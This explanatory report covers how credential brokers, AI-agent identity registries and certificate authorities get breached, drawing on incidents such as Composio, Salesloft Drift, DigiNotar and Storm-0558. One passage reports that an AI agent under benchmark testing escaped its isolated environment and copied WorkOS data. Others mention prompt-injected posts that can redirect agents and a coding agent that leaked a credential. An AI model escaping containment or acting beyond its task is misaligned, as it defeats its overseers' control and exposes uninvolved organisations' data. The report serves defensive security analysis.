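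Composio's list of leaked connections contains 5,001 for GitHub, where developers store code, and 41 for other applications, including 12 for Gmail. Nineteen of the 41 were Composio's own test accounts. The company put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had roughly 1.7 million. Under the model of one shared store, a compromise exposes everyone, but the confirmed theft here was far smaller. The published figures don't show whether the separation between projects helped, the intruder mainly wanted code, or the intruder ran out of time.

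The 0.3% may also understate the exposure. Composio thought the intruder had probably reached a secondary cache containing 5,241 API keys, which developers use to send the broker instructions. Someone with one such key can act through the accounts of all the users in a project. In Morag's test, a single read-only request with a full-access key returned the Gmail access and refresh tokens, the GitHub token and an API key for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Composio did not establish that anyone had used the cached keys, and it said the effects beyond the confirmed list were unknown.

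After the breach, Composio stopped returning usable tokens for such requests. Someone with a leaked key might still be able to read mail through the broker, as Morag also did in the test, but cancelling the key would end that access. A refresh token that a thief has already copied keeps working at Google or GitHub until someone revokes it there.

### Revoking a hundred services' worth of tokens

Composio first revoked every user's GitHub token, whether or not it was on the list. By May 24 it had revoked what it could across about 100 services. Customers had until 11 p.m. Pacific time on May 23 to replace their Composio API keys. The company then began deleting all the older keys, and any product still using one stopped working.

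These measures caused outages. Composio acknowledged that cancelling the 5,241 cached keys might have taken down customers' live products. It restricted many other keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach, which locked out some customers who had valid keys but connected from a new address. One of the stolen GitHub tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. The company deliberately took its dashboard offline while it disguised that code so that the intruder could not search it for further weaknesses.

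Composio could not revoke some credentials itself. It said these made up under 5% of connections, which out of 1.7 million could still be tens of thousands. Most services don't let a broker cancel an API key. Google rejects requests to revoke certain tokens when a company's administrator has approved the application for the whole organization, so those tokens stay valid. Composio asked customers to have their users cancel such credentials at each service, and asked more than 50 providers, including Notion, Datadog and OpenAI, to cancel them from their side.

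Deleting a connection at the broker doesn't solve this either. As the bulletin warned, it may remove the broker's copy of the token but leave the token valid at the relying service. O'Leary's September article explains that Composio can ask the service to revoke a token when a customer deletes the connection, but this option is off by default. Composio's *Connected Accounts* calls such revocation "best effort".

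During the incident, Composio promised to let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that the company could not decrypt their credentials by itself. According to O'Leary, this option had shipped by September 2026, but customers had to set it up with Composio.

### What the breach required of Hyperagent

Hyperagent, a platform for AI agents, used the broker Composio to reach its customers' accounts. Composio held the customers' tokens, though they had dealt with Hyperagent.

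According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Composio told Hyperagent late on May 21 that the breach had affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens. Hyperagent notified those customers the next day. On May 23 it found further unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio now could not rule out that the intruder had reached other tokens. Hyperagent switched off every integration that ran through Composio. By May 24 it had built a page showing each customer which accounts they had connected and how.

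Hyperagent checked for itself that the OAuth tokens Composio reported revoking no longer worked. Neither company could cancel the API keys, so customers had to log in to each service, delete the old key and create a new one. Hyperagent also advised them to check the access logs of every connected service for the period since May 21. That could easily take an afternoon for someone with twenty accounts, and few people would know what a suspicious entry looks like.

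Two other companies disabled their Composio integrations. Hatz AI did so after Composio first told it that it was unaffected, then recommended that all users replace their keys. Mintlify, which makes software for publishing documentation, had kept its GitHub and GitLab connections in-house, so the breach did not expose them. Since GitHub tokens made up almost the entire confirmed theft, that decision probably protected Mintlify's customers from most of the harm.

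Hyperagent's long-term plan was to build its own integrations and store the credentials itself. This removes one company from the chain and splits a large store of credentials into smaller ones. But Hyperagent then becomes a permission broker and has to protect the stored credentials itself, whereas Composio does that work full-time.

### Three more thefts

Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Drift could connect to 58 other tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*, and Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens and API keys for these connections. Many customers linked Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records.

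An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft*, and then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, dated the thefts from customers to August 8 through at least August 18. Google's analysts counted more than 700 organizations as potentially affected. One Google analyst explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

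On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all tokens for the connection between their products, and the thefts from Salesforce stopped. The intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, although Salesloft had at first believed that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google revoked those tokens itself. Customers had to replace API keys themselves. One apparent victim may no longer have been a Drift customer, so a stored credential may have outlasted the contract.

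Cloudflare (2025), a network security company and one of the victims, reports that the intruder entered its Salesforce system on August 12, explored it for several days, and on August 17 copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut the connection on August 20, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until August 23. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text and replaced them all. The intruder had been searching the stolen records for such credentials, which could be used for further thefts.

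Context.ai is a smaller company, but one careless grant of access spread the damage far beyond it. In June 2025 it released an office suite whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had apparently signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, but its Google settings let the employee grant these permissions without anyone else's approval.

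Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai noticed the intruder in its cloud environment in March and shut the environment down, but the intruder had already copied OAuth tokens, which the shutdown didn't cancel. Context.ai learned of the theft from Vercel only in April. By then the intruder had taken over the employee's Google account and used it to reach Vercel's own systems. A bulletin by Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often put passwords and API keys. Vercel estimated that the Context.ai compromise could have affected hundreds of users across many organizations. It published the application's identifier so that account owners and administrators could find the application and remove its access, and it closed the incident on October 16.

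Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors, stored OAuth tokens for the customers' Salesforce accounts and other sales systems. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, an intruder used a stolen GitHub credential to add code to the service that connected Klue to these systems, and collected the tokens. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports, citing Huntress, a security company that was one of the victims, that Klue had apparently created the credential to test an integration, abandoned the project and left the credential active.

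The intruder copied business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, and an extortion group later threatened to publish customers' data. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) lists five security companies, an insurance-services provider and a social media analytics firm among the victims. Klue replaced the tokens on the morning of June 12, the day after the theft began. Klue says Salesforce warned it, but Poireault reports that ReliaQuest, one of the five security companies, noticed first and alerted Klue.

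| Operator | What it stored | How far the access reached | How long it lasted | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composio | OAuth tokens and API keys for over 1,000 applications | 5,042 confirmed connections, possibly more through the cached keys | About eight hours for the GitHub tokens, unclear for the rest | Composio in most cases; otherwise the principals or the services |
| Salesloft (Drift) | OAuth tokens and API keys for up to 58 tools | Over 700 organizations, potentially | At least ten days | Salesloft and Salesforce; Google for mail tokens; customers for API keys |
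| Context.ai | OAuth tokens for users' work accounts | Hundreds of users, potentially, and through one of them some of Vercel's customers | Probably weeks | Account owners and their Google administrators |
| Klue | OAuth tokens for Salesforce and other sales systems | Sales records of at least seven companies | About a day | Klue and Salesforce |

The company that stored the tokens was not always the first to notice the theft. Vercel noticed the theft from Context.ai, and either Salesforce or a customer noticed the one from Klue. A relying service as large as Salesforce can see one application behaving strangely in many customers' accounts at once and disable it for everyone. Salesforce's size helped here, even though it also held the records that the thieves wanted.

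In each of these four cases, the thief used genuine credentials that customers had granted voluntarily, and the damage spread to organizations whose own systems had no flaw. The cases are weaker evidence of how often brokers fail, because companies without breaches have nothing to report and nobody has a reliable count of how many companies store tokens for others.

### A breach that missed the credentials

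WorkOS sells login and authorization software for applications and agents, including a vault for encrypted data. In October 2026 someone breached the company's systems, but its customers' tokens apparently stayed safe. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) states that the breach affected only data from its sales and support systems, such as contact details, account histories, and excerpts from calls and Slack conversations. An independent forensics firm confirmed this.

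The intruder was an AI agent that a security researcher was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark. It escaped its isolated test environment and found an internal WorkOS tool that the company had mistakenly left open to the internet. The tool accepted a weak, predictable credential meant for software development. The agent first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. After WorkOS announced the breach, the researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

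At both WorkOS and Composio, the weak point was an internal tool that customers never saw. Composio's tool gave access to repair systems and then to the place where calls run. The WorkOS tool gathered records for salespeople, and the agent apparently got no further. This suggests that a broker's customers should ask which internal systems can reach the vault, as well as how it encrypts its contents. WorkOS is only one case, though, and an agent working through a benchmark may not have looked for deeper access, whereas a determined thief would have.

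A theft of support data alone can also expose credentials, as happened with Cloudflare's 104 tokens. WorkOS did not report finding any in the records that the agent copied.

### Keys left on laptops

Defenders of brokers can reply that the alternative, keeping credentials on Ana's laptop or in the startup's code, is worse.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* supports this with evidence from the spring of 2025. The security company examined software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other tools. Many of the connectors, including official ones for GitLab and Google Maps, read long-term API keys from configuration files that stored them as plain text. On a Mac, one widely used AI application let every user and program on the machine read its configuration file. Two coding applications left their conversation logs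 open in the same way, including any keys users had typed into the chat. To collect these keys, a thief needs only another program on the laptop that can read files. An automatic backup may also copy the keys to a cloud account their owner has forgotten.

An agent that holds a credential can also leak it by accident. In November 2026 Together AI, which runs language models for other companies, disclosed that its coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an outsider used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts. A broker that attaches the credential outside the agent's reach prevents this particular mistake.

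Scattering credentials doesn't rule out mass theft either. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* described a campaign in November 2026 in which attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to submit changes to 61,764 repositories. That is almost as many accounts as the GitHub connections stolen from Composio, and the campaign didn't depend on a central broker. Shared software can also expose many credentials at once. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported that attackers used a master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software package designed to steal credentials. A thousand developers who each guarded their own keys could have lost them by installing the same update.

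Cleaning up after a theft is also harder without a broker. Choubey, whose employer sells the broker, points out that an application with a key in its settings usually has to be rebuilt, tested and restarted before it can use a new one, while a broker can block a connection immediately. The Composio breach showed that blocking a connection is different from revoking the token behind it. But a broker at least has a list of the keys, while a company that keeps them in fifty places first has to find them.

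This reply is strong when the alternative is plain-text files, but a developer who uses a broker still has to protect the key that controls it. Morag and colleagues at Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, found hundreds of public files containing credentials for AI infrastructure, including dozens of API keys for brokers and similar services. A vice president of engineering had published a Composio key this way. A developer who used to store twenty keys may now have one that opens all twenty accounts, unless its permissions are narrow.

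Credentials can also be stored more safely on a user's own machine. Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS, and wants more services to offer OAuth with short-lived, narrow tokens. A fair comparison would be between a well-run broker and a laptop that uses these protections. Even then, the broker would probably suffer fewer thefts per principal. But a stolen laptop would expose Ana's accounts and perhaps her employer's, while an attacker who reached the broker's execution environment might gain access to a large share of its 1.7 million connections. The keys found in configuration files are therefore a good reason to stop storing credentials in plain text, but a much weaker reason to store so many of them in one place.

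## Agent identity registries: forgery, errors and the power to exclude

The greater danger to an identity registry is that someone will change its records, not copy them. The registry publishes names, owners and public keys for anyone to read, so a thief gains little by copying them. It can do its job without storing secrets, unlike a permission broker, which attracts thieves because of the secrets it stores.

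### From enrolment to removal

Suppose the startup that built Ana's travel agent wants airlines to recognize the agent. The startup applies to the registry by sending the agent's name, its public key, and an address where other systems can reach it. If the registry accepts every application, it may soon list thousands of agents that nobody is accountable for. If its requirements are too strict, newcomers stay out, and a dishonest administrator can sell exceptions.

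The registry then checks who is responsible for the agent. A simple way is to make applicants prove that they control something they already have. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MCP Registry does this. The publisher logs in through GitHub. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must also add a code to the domain's DNS records, which only the domain's owner should be able to edit. These checks don't show that the applicant is a real company, and a thief who has taken over the startup's GitHub account can pass the GitHub check. A mistake at this step can also put the blame on the wrong party, because an airline that loses money to an agent will pursue whoever the registry names.

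Next, the registry links the agent to its public key. A careful registry first makes the startup sign a fresh message to prove it holds the matching private key. Without this check, an impostor could list another agent's public key under his own name and take credit for that agent's requests. A corrupt administrator, or an intruder using the administrator's account, can replace the agent's key with a swindler's. Airlines will then accept the swindler's signature and reject the real agent's.

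It is also unclear what the key should identify. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration of an agent may run as thousands of copies at once, and that cryptography cannot distinguish a copied key from the original. They describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model and its software version in the identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This could expose a secretly altered model, but the startup would need a new record after every routine update.

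The registry publishes the finished record, often with its own signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can show the airline forged entries without accessing the registry's database.

When the airline receives a request, it looks up the agent's key in the registry. A compromised registry can give one airline a false key while showing everyone else the correct one, so the startup sees nothing wrong when it checks its own entry. Even if the registry isn't compromised, its operator may learn which airline looked up which agent. Services often keep copies of what they looked up, which lets them continue if the registry goes down. But those copies can also keep a false key in use after the registry has corrected it.

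Finally, the registry removes agents whose keys have been stolen or whose makers have closed down. If it acts too slowly, the thief keeps using the stolen key. If it removes Ana's agent by mistake, every airline that relies on the registry may refuse the agent, even though nobody has forged anything.

Even a registry that does all this correctly cannot show what an agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues observe that malicious text can change an agent's goals moments after the agent proves its identity.

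### Who can change an entry alone

Singh and colleagues compared five systems as they stood in 2025. The researchers favor decentralized designs, and some of them were helping to build two of the five systems, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA index, so their descriptions are more useful than their verdicts. The table lists who can change an entry without anyone else's agreement, as inferred from those descriptions.

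| System | Who can add an entry | Who can alter or delete it alone | When others learn of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account, who must also control the domain for a domain-based name | The registry's operator; the publisher can add new versions | When their software next checks the registry |
| A2A Agent Cards | Anyone with a website | Whoever controls that website | When they next fetch the card |
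| AGNTCY directory | Publishers who sign their records | Nobody can alter a record under the same identifier; each host can delete its own copy | When they look up the new identifier |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An organization's administrators and its agent-building tools | The organization's administrators, or Microsoft | When Microsoft's platform synchronizes it |
| NANDA index | A participating registry | The registry that signed the entry | In under a second for a withdrawn credential, by design |

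The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to agents, not the agents themselves, but it shows how a central registry works. One operator controls the database. Applications serve users from their own copies of it, so an outage at the registry doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone's work, but corrections take longer to reach users. The registry also depends on GitHub, where a stolen account may be enough to publish a false new version of a server's listing.

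A2A has no central list that agents must apply to join or can be removed from. The startup publishes its agent card on its own website, and airlines rely on the certificate authority that issued the site's certificate. Nobody else can delete the card, but a fraudster's card has the same protection.

AGNTCY's directory names each record with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents. Changing one letter produces a different name, so a host cannot alter a record without detection. Several hosts can store identical copies, and if one deletes its copy, airlines may find the record at another. However, an airline relies on Sigstore, a service for signing software, to know who wrote a record. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is a partly centralized root of trust, and suggest adding proofs on a blockchain.

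The NANDA index contains signed entries of at most 120 bytes that point to fuller descriptions of agents elsewhere. The registry that signs an entry could still point it to a false description. Other parties sign the claims in the description, often with credentials that last less than five minutes. The short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it also means an agent soon loses its credential if the issuer stops renewing it. Plans called for 15 universities to host the index so that no one institution would control it.

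Entra Agent ID is the clearest case of a registry inside a company. An agent that Ana's employer builds with Microsoft's tools appears there automatically, and the employer's administrators manage it alongside the accounts of human staff. Microsoft runs the platform for every employer that uses it.

### An administrator role that reached too far

Microsoft created an Agent ID Administrator role so that an employer could delegate this work, and documented the role as limited to agent-related objects. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, published in April 2026 by Silverfort, a company that sells identity-security software, explains how that limit failed.

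Someone with the role could become the owner of almost any software account in the organization, whether or not an agent used it. Microsoft calls these accounts "service principals", though they are not principals in the sense of people for whom agents act. The new owner could then add a credential and log in as that software. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over a software account that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful one in the directory.

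According to Silverfort, the likely cause is that Microsoft built agent identities on the same objects as ordinary software accounts, and the permission check didn't distinguish between them. Microsoft's documentation marked the role as privileged, but its administration screen didn't, so an employer might have assigned the role with too little scrutiny.

About 99% of the customer organizations Silverfort examined had at least one software account with powerful rights. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of that group had more than 100 of them. But few organizations used the new role, so the share at immediate risk was much smaller than 99%. The report mentions no attack that used the flaw.

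Silverfort found the problem on February 24, 2026, and reported it on March 1. Silverfort says Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 26, finished deploying the fix everywhere by April 9, paid a bounty and promised to correct the on-screen label. The platform was still in preview at the time.

An administrator could exploit the flaw only within their own organization, so a rogue employee at Ana's company could not have used it to take over the airline's accounts. But because Microsoft ran the check centrally, every organization had the same flaw and only Microsoft could fix it. Central operation also allowed Microsoft to fix it for everyone in less than six weeks.

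### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its database served as the site's identity registry, recording each agent, its owner and the API key it used to post. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the database.

Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all the code. The site's pages contained a key for connecting to the database. This is normal for the database product Moltbook used, as long as the developer also sets rules for what each visitor may see and change, but Moltbook had no such rules. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found the key within minutes of browsing the site.

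Moltbook's database held API keys for 1.5 million agents, and an intruder could have used an agent's key to post as that agent. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations included keys for OpenAI's services, so an intruder could also have gained access to an unrelated company's services.

Moltbook's registry was already failing at enrolment, so its entries showed almost nothing about how many agents existed or what they were. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions with a simple program, and Moltbook couldn't distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script.

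Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31. The repair took four rounds and a little over three hours. After the first round, outsiders could no longer read the API keys, but Wiz could still edit any post on the site. Agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

If Moltbook had identified agents by public keys instead of API keys, reading the database would not have let anyone impersonate them. Write access would still have been dangerous, because an intruder could have replaced an agent's public key with their own. A registry therefore needs protection against changes even if it stores no secrets. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same misconfiguration, which suggests it was not hard to find.

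### A forged sign-in for any mailbox

In 2023, hackers forged Microsoft's sign-in tokens without needing to change a database entry. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The report concerns people's mailboxes, but an agent registry that signs its records could fail in the same way.

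A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the process. The responsible staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

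A Microsoft consumer signing key should have worked only for consumer mail. But customers had asked for a single place to look up the company's signing keys, so Microsoft listed its consumer and business keys together without adequately updating the software that services used to distinguish them. As a result, business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The list contained only genuine keys, but the services didn't check what each key was authorized to sign. An airline that looks up keys in an agent registry could make the same mistake if it accepted any listed key for any kind of request.

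The key and this flaw together let the group open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online. The group chose its targets carefully, and the confirmed victims were 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

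The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on June 15, 2023. Its security staff had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. When the department called the next day, Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. Microsoft took ten days to establish that the tokens had not come from its own identity system. Most victims could not have discovered the intrusion themselves, because only Microsoft could identify them.

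Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, and the group almost immediately turned to phishing, a sign that its forged tokens no longer worked. Working out how the group had stolen the key was much harder. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including a theoretical quantum computer and an insider. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realized it had no evidence for part of it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. It still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review that month.

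The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. Better key management could therefore have reduced the risk without splitting up the service, but it would not have changed how much access one signing key could give.

### How websites recognize agents

A registry can also shut agents out even when it works as its operator intends. The most public dispute over this power concerns Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites.

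Those websites have good reasons to tell agents apart. An airline may receive automated requests from Ana's agent, a competitor copying its prices and a thief testing stolen cards. If it can't distinguish them, it has to admit the thief or turn Ana away. The problem is growing. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said bot traffic overtook human traffic on the internet for the first time in June 2026, The Decoder reported.

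Websites have traditionally recognized programs by their network addresses and the names they give themselves. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that both are unreliable. Any program can use another's name, and agents often use addresses rented from a cloud company, so an address may reveal little about who is using it. An agent could instead share a secret with each website, but this would be impractical for more than a few sites.

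Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, and Major, at Google, propose signatures instead. Their draft is part of a standard called Web Bot Auth, which works as follows:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website decides whether to admit, limit or block requests from agents using that address.

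A valid signature ties the request to that address, but it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether Ana authorized it to book anything. An operator with a bad reputation can start again under a new address. The draft leaves all judgments about trust to individual websites and gives them no way to share those judgments. It was still a working document in September 2026.

### Who decides which agents are welcome

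Cloudflare makes some of those judgments for its customers. Lee announced its "signed agents" category in *The age of agents* in August 2025. To qualify, an agent had to take directions mainly from end users, send signed requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. Its operator applied through a form. The first agents from outside the company were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

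On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged this category into its list of Verified bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself honestly and not to abuse its access, for example by sending too many requests or evading a website owner's preferences. The Decoder reported that Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically but now also considers each bot's category. Website owners can also set their own rules.

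A small hotel has no time to judge hundreds of agents, so it benefits from a list maintained by a company like Cloudflare. Cloudflare sees traffic to many websites and may notice an agent misbehaving at one before it reaches another. A startup that builds an agent benefits too, since one application can get the agent recognized at many sites. Cloudflare also publishes its directory, including each bot's traffic patterns, so outsiders can at least see which agents it has accepted.

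Critics mostly object to who controls the list. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts signatures as the right long-term foundation but argues that Cloudflare has strengthened its own business by both deciding which agents get access and controlling that access. Cloudflare has a direct interest in these decisions because it sells a remote browser for agents, Browser Rendering, which it put in the signed-agents category at launch. Cloudflare also recognized two competitors, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, but a smaller competitor has to trust that it will get the same treatment.

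Applicants have also been told little about the decisions. According to PPC Land, until August 28, 2026, an operator who submitted the form could wait indefinitely without any record of what had happened. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, acknowledged operators found the process "a black box". Cloudflare now shows whether it has accepted or rejected a submission. Submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so automatic checks have replaced much of the manual review. Laxman wrote that rejected applicants would see the reason and could try again, but according to another Cloudflare page, the dashboard doesn't show the reason and applicants should contact support. Laxman gives no figure for rejections, so it's impossible to tell from his post whether Cloudflare favors large companies.

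Removal could be harsher than rejection. Cloudflare's policy allows it to remove a service from its "global allowlist" if an attacker compromises the service's network addresses or if the service leaves vulnerabilities unpatched. This protects websites but can penalize an operator that is the victim of an attack. Many people's agents may share the same service, so one customer's abuse or one break-in could also count against Ana. Cloudflare recognizes part of this problem. It warns that trusting the operator of such an "intermediary" doesn't mean trusting every user, and it is experimenting with passing on information about the user behind each request. That would make blocking more precise but reduce Ana's privacy somewhat.

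An earlier essay in Tech Policy Press made a related objection to Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages. It warned that large companies would pay for access while researchers and small startups lost it. The argument about payment doesn't carry over directly to agents, because booking one flight for Ana is different from copying a newspaper's archive. But the concern about newcomers still applies, since a new travel agent needs access to attract users but may need an established record before websites will give it access.

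Cloudflare's defenders can point out that nobody has to use its list. OpenAI tells website owners that two other companies, HUMAN and Vercel, also check the signatures of ChatGPT's browser automatically. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a format for lists of agents that anyone could write and websites could import. The hotel could then use a travel association's list instead of its security provider's. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reports that Cloudflare has also argued for letting visitors prove "behavior without proving identity", which might reduce the need for lists of named agents.

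These alternatives weaken the claim that Cloudflare controls access to the web, but they don't remove its influence. Laxman wrote that Verified status "increasingly determines whether sites across Cloudflare's network can easily allow" a bot. The hotel can override Cloudflare's choice, but it has little reason to investigate an unfamiliar agent for one booking it may never notice losing. The startup could lose access to thousands of such hotels. It depends less on Cloudflare if the hotels use different security providers, but it then needs each provider's approval, while ChatGPT's browser is already on their lists.

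The need to tell agents apart is a strong argument for signatures and a reasonable one for shared lists. It is a weak argument for letting one company write the list, apply it by default and handle complaints about it, because signatures work just as well with someone else's list.

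## Certificate authorities: compromises and repairs

Since the 1990s, website owners have depended on other companies' lists of certificate authorities, the organizations that sign statements binding a public key to a website's name. Every browser relies on such a list, and if a site's authority isn't on it, visitors see a security warning instead of the site. Certificate authorities have already had several of the failures that agent registries may face.

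### How a browser checks a website

When Ana opens her airline's website, her browser has to make sure it has reached the airline and not an impostor who controls the hotel's wifi. The airline prepared for this in advance. It generated a key pair, applied to an authority for a certificate, and proved that it controlled the domain, typically by placing a code from the authority on its website or in its DNS records. The authority then signed a certificate containing the domain name, the airline's public key and an expiry date. When Ana visits, the check goes like this:

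1. The site sends its certificate, along with one or more certificates belonging to the authority.
2. The browser follows the chain of signatures. An intermediate key signed the airline's certificate, and a root key signed the intermediate's certificate.
3. The browser looks for that root key in its root list.
4. It compares the domain name in the certificate with the one in the address bar, and checks the dates.
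5. The site signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. This proves that it holds the key, since anyone can copy a certificate.

Intermediate certificates let an authority keep its root key offline, and let a browser maker block one intermediate without dropping the whole authority. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the most important root lists.

### Any authority can vouch for any site

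None of these steps checks whether the airline chose the authority that signed the certificate, so Ana's browser will accept a certificate for the airline's domain from any authority on its list. In the early 2010s, somewhere between 250 and 700 organizations in 57 countries could issue certificates that browsers accepted, and authoritarian governments ran some of these organizations. As with the hundred identity registries in the earlier calculation, each additional authority gave attackers another target.

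Domain owners can now publish a DNS record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for them, and authorities must check it. This helps when someone tries to trick an honest authority, but an intruder inside an authority can skip the check. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz made this point about a similar proposal in the comments on Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011).

### The break-in at DigiNotar

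DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites, legally binding digital signatures and many government services. In 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and used them to issue false certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the intrusion for the security company Fox-IT.

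DigiNotar had strong physical security. Employees had to pass through several doors to reach the signing servers, including one with a hand scanner and a PIN. But on June 17 an intruder entered over the network, through a public web server running software with a known flaw. The company had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall allowed many exceptions. By July 1 the intruder had worked through other machines to the segment containing the signing servers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, a single username and a weak password gave access to all of those servers.

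The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request so that the key never has to leave it. Employees activated each key with a smartcard and a PIN. But some servers automatically signed routine lists of revoked certificates, which suggests that their keys were left active. The intruder therefore only had to get the module to sign, without stealing a key. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10.

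DigiNotar's daily check of issued certificates against its office records had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, it immediately revealed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find, found more over the following week, and by the end of July believed they had contained the problem. They did not tell Mozilla, although some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's site.

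The intruder had taken over all eight of DigiNotar's signing servers and tampered with the logs stored on them. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. IEEE Spectrum reported that the names on the certificates included the CIA, MI6 and Mossad.

### Spying on Gmail users in Iran

DigiNotar's staff had missed a certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com. From August 4, attackers used it on a large scale against people in Iran. They probably planted false addresses in the DNS servers of Iranian internet providers, which sent people trying to reach Gmail to an imitation site. The certificate made the site look genuine to their browsers. The attackers could then capture passwords, read mail, and use a victim's mailbox to reset passwords at other services.

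Investigators could estimate the scale because many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. The requests came from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

The server returned "good" for more than 650,000 of these requests. Following the standard practice of the time, it rejected only certificates that DigiNotar had revoked and treated unknown serial numbers as valid, so it confirmed a certificate that DigiNotar did not know it had issued. On September 1, DigiNotar reversed the rule so that the server rejected any certificate missing from the company's records.

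The certificate came to light on August 28, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome had an extra check, called pinning, that accepted only certain authorities for Google's own domains. The fraud was discovered because Google made both the browser and the website. Ana's airline would not have had this protection, and Veditz doubted that building exceptions into browsers could work for the whole web.

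Fox-IT found traces pointing to an intruder in Iran. A script on one of the servers also contained a signature that investigators had seen after an attack on another authority, Comodo, that March.

### Removing an authority that a government relied on

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing the authority completely: DigiNotar had not reported the breach, nobody could tell how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's security team believed a separate process had protected them. An audit soon led the government to withdraw that assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

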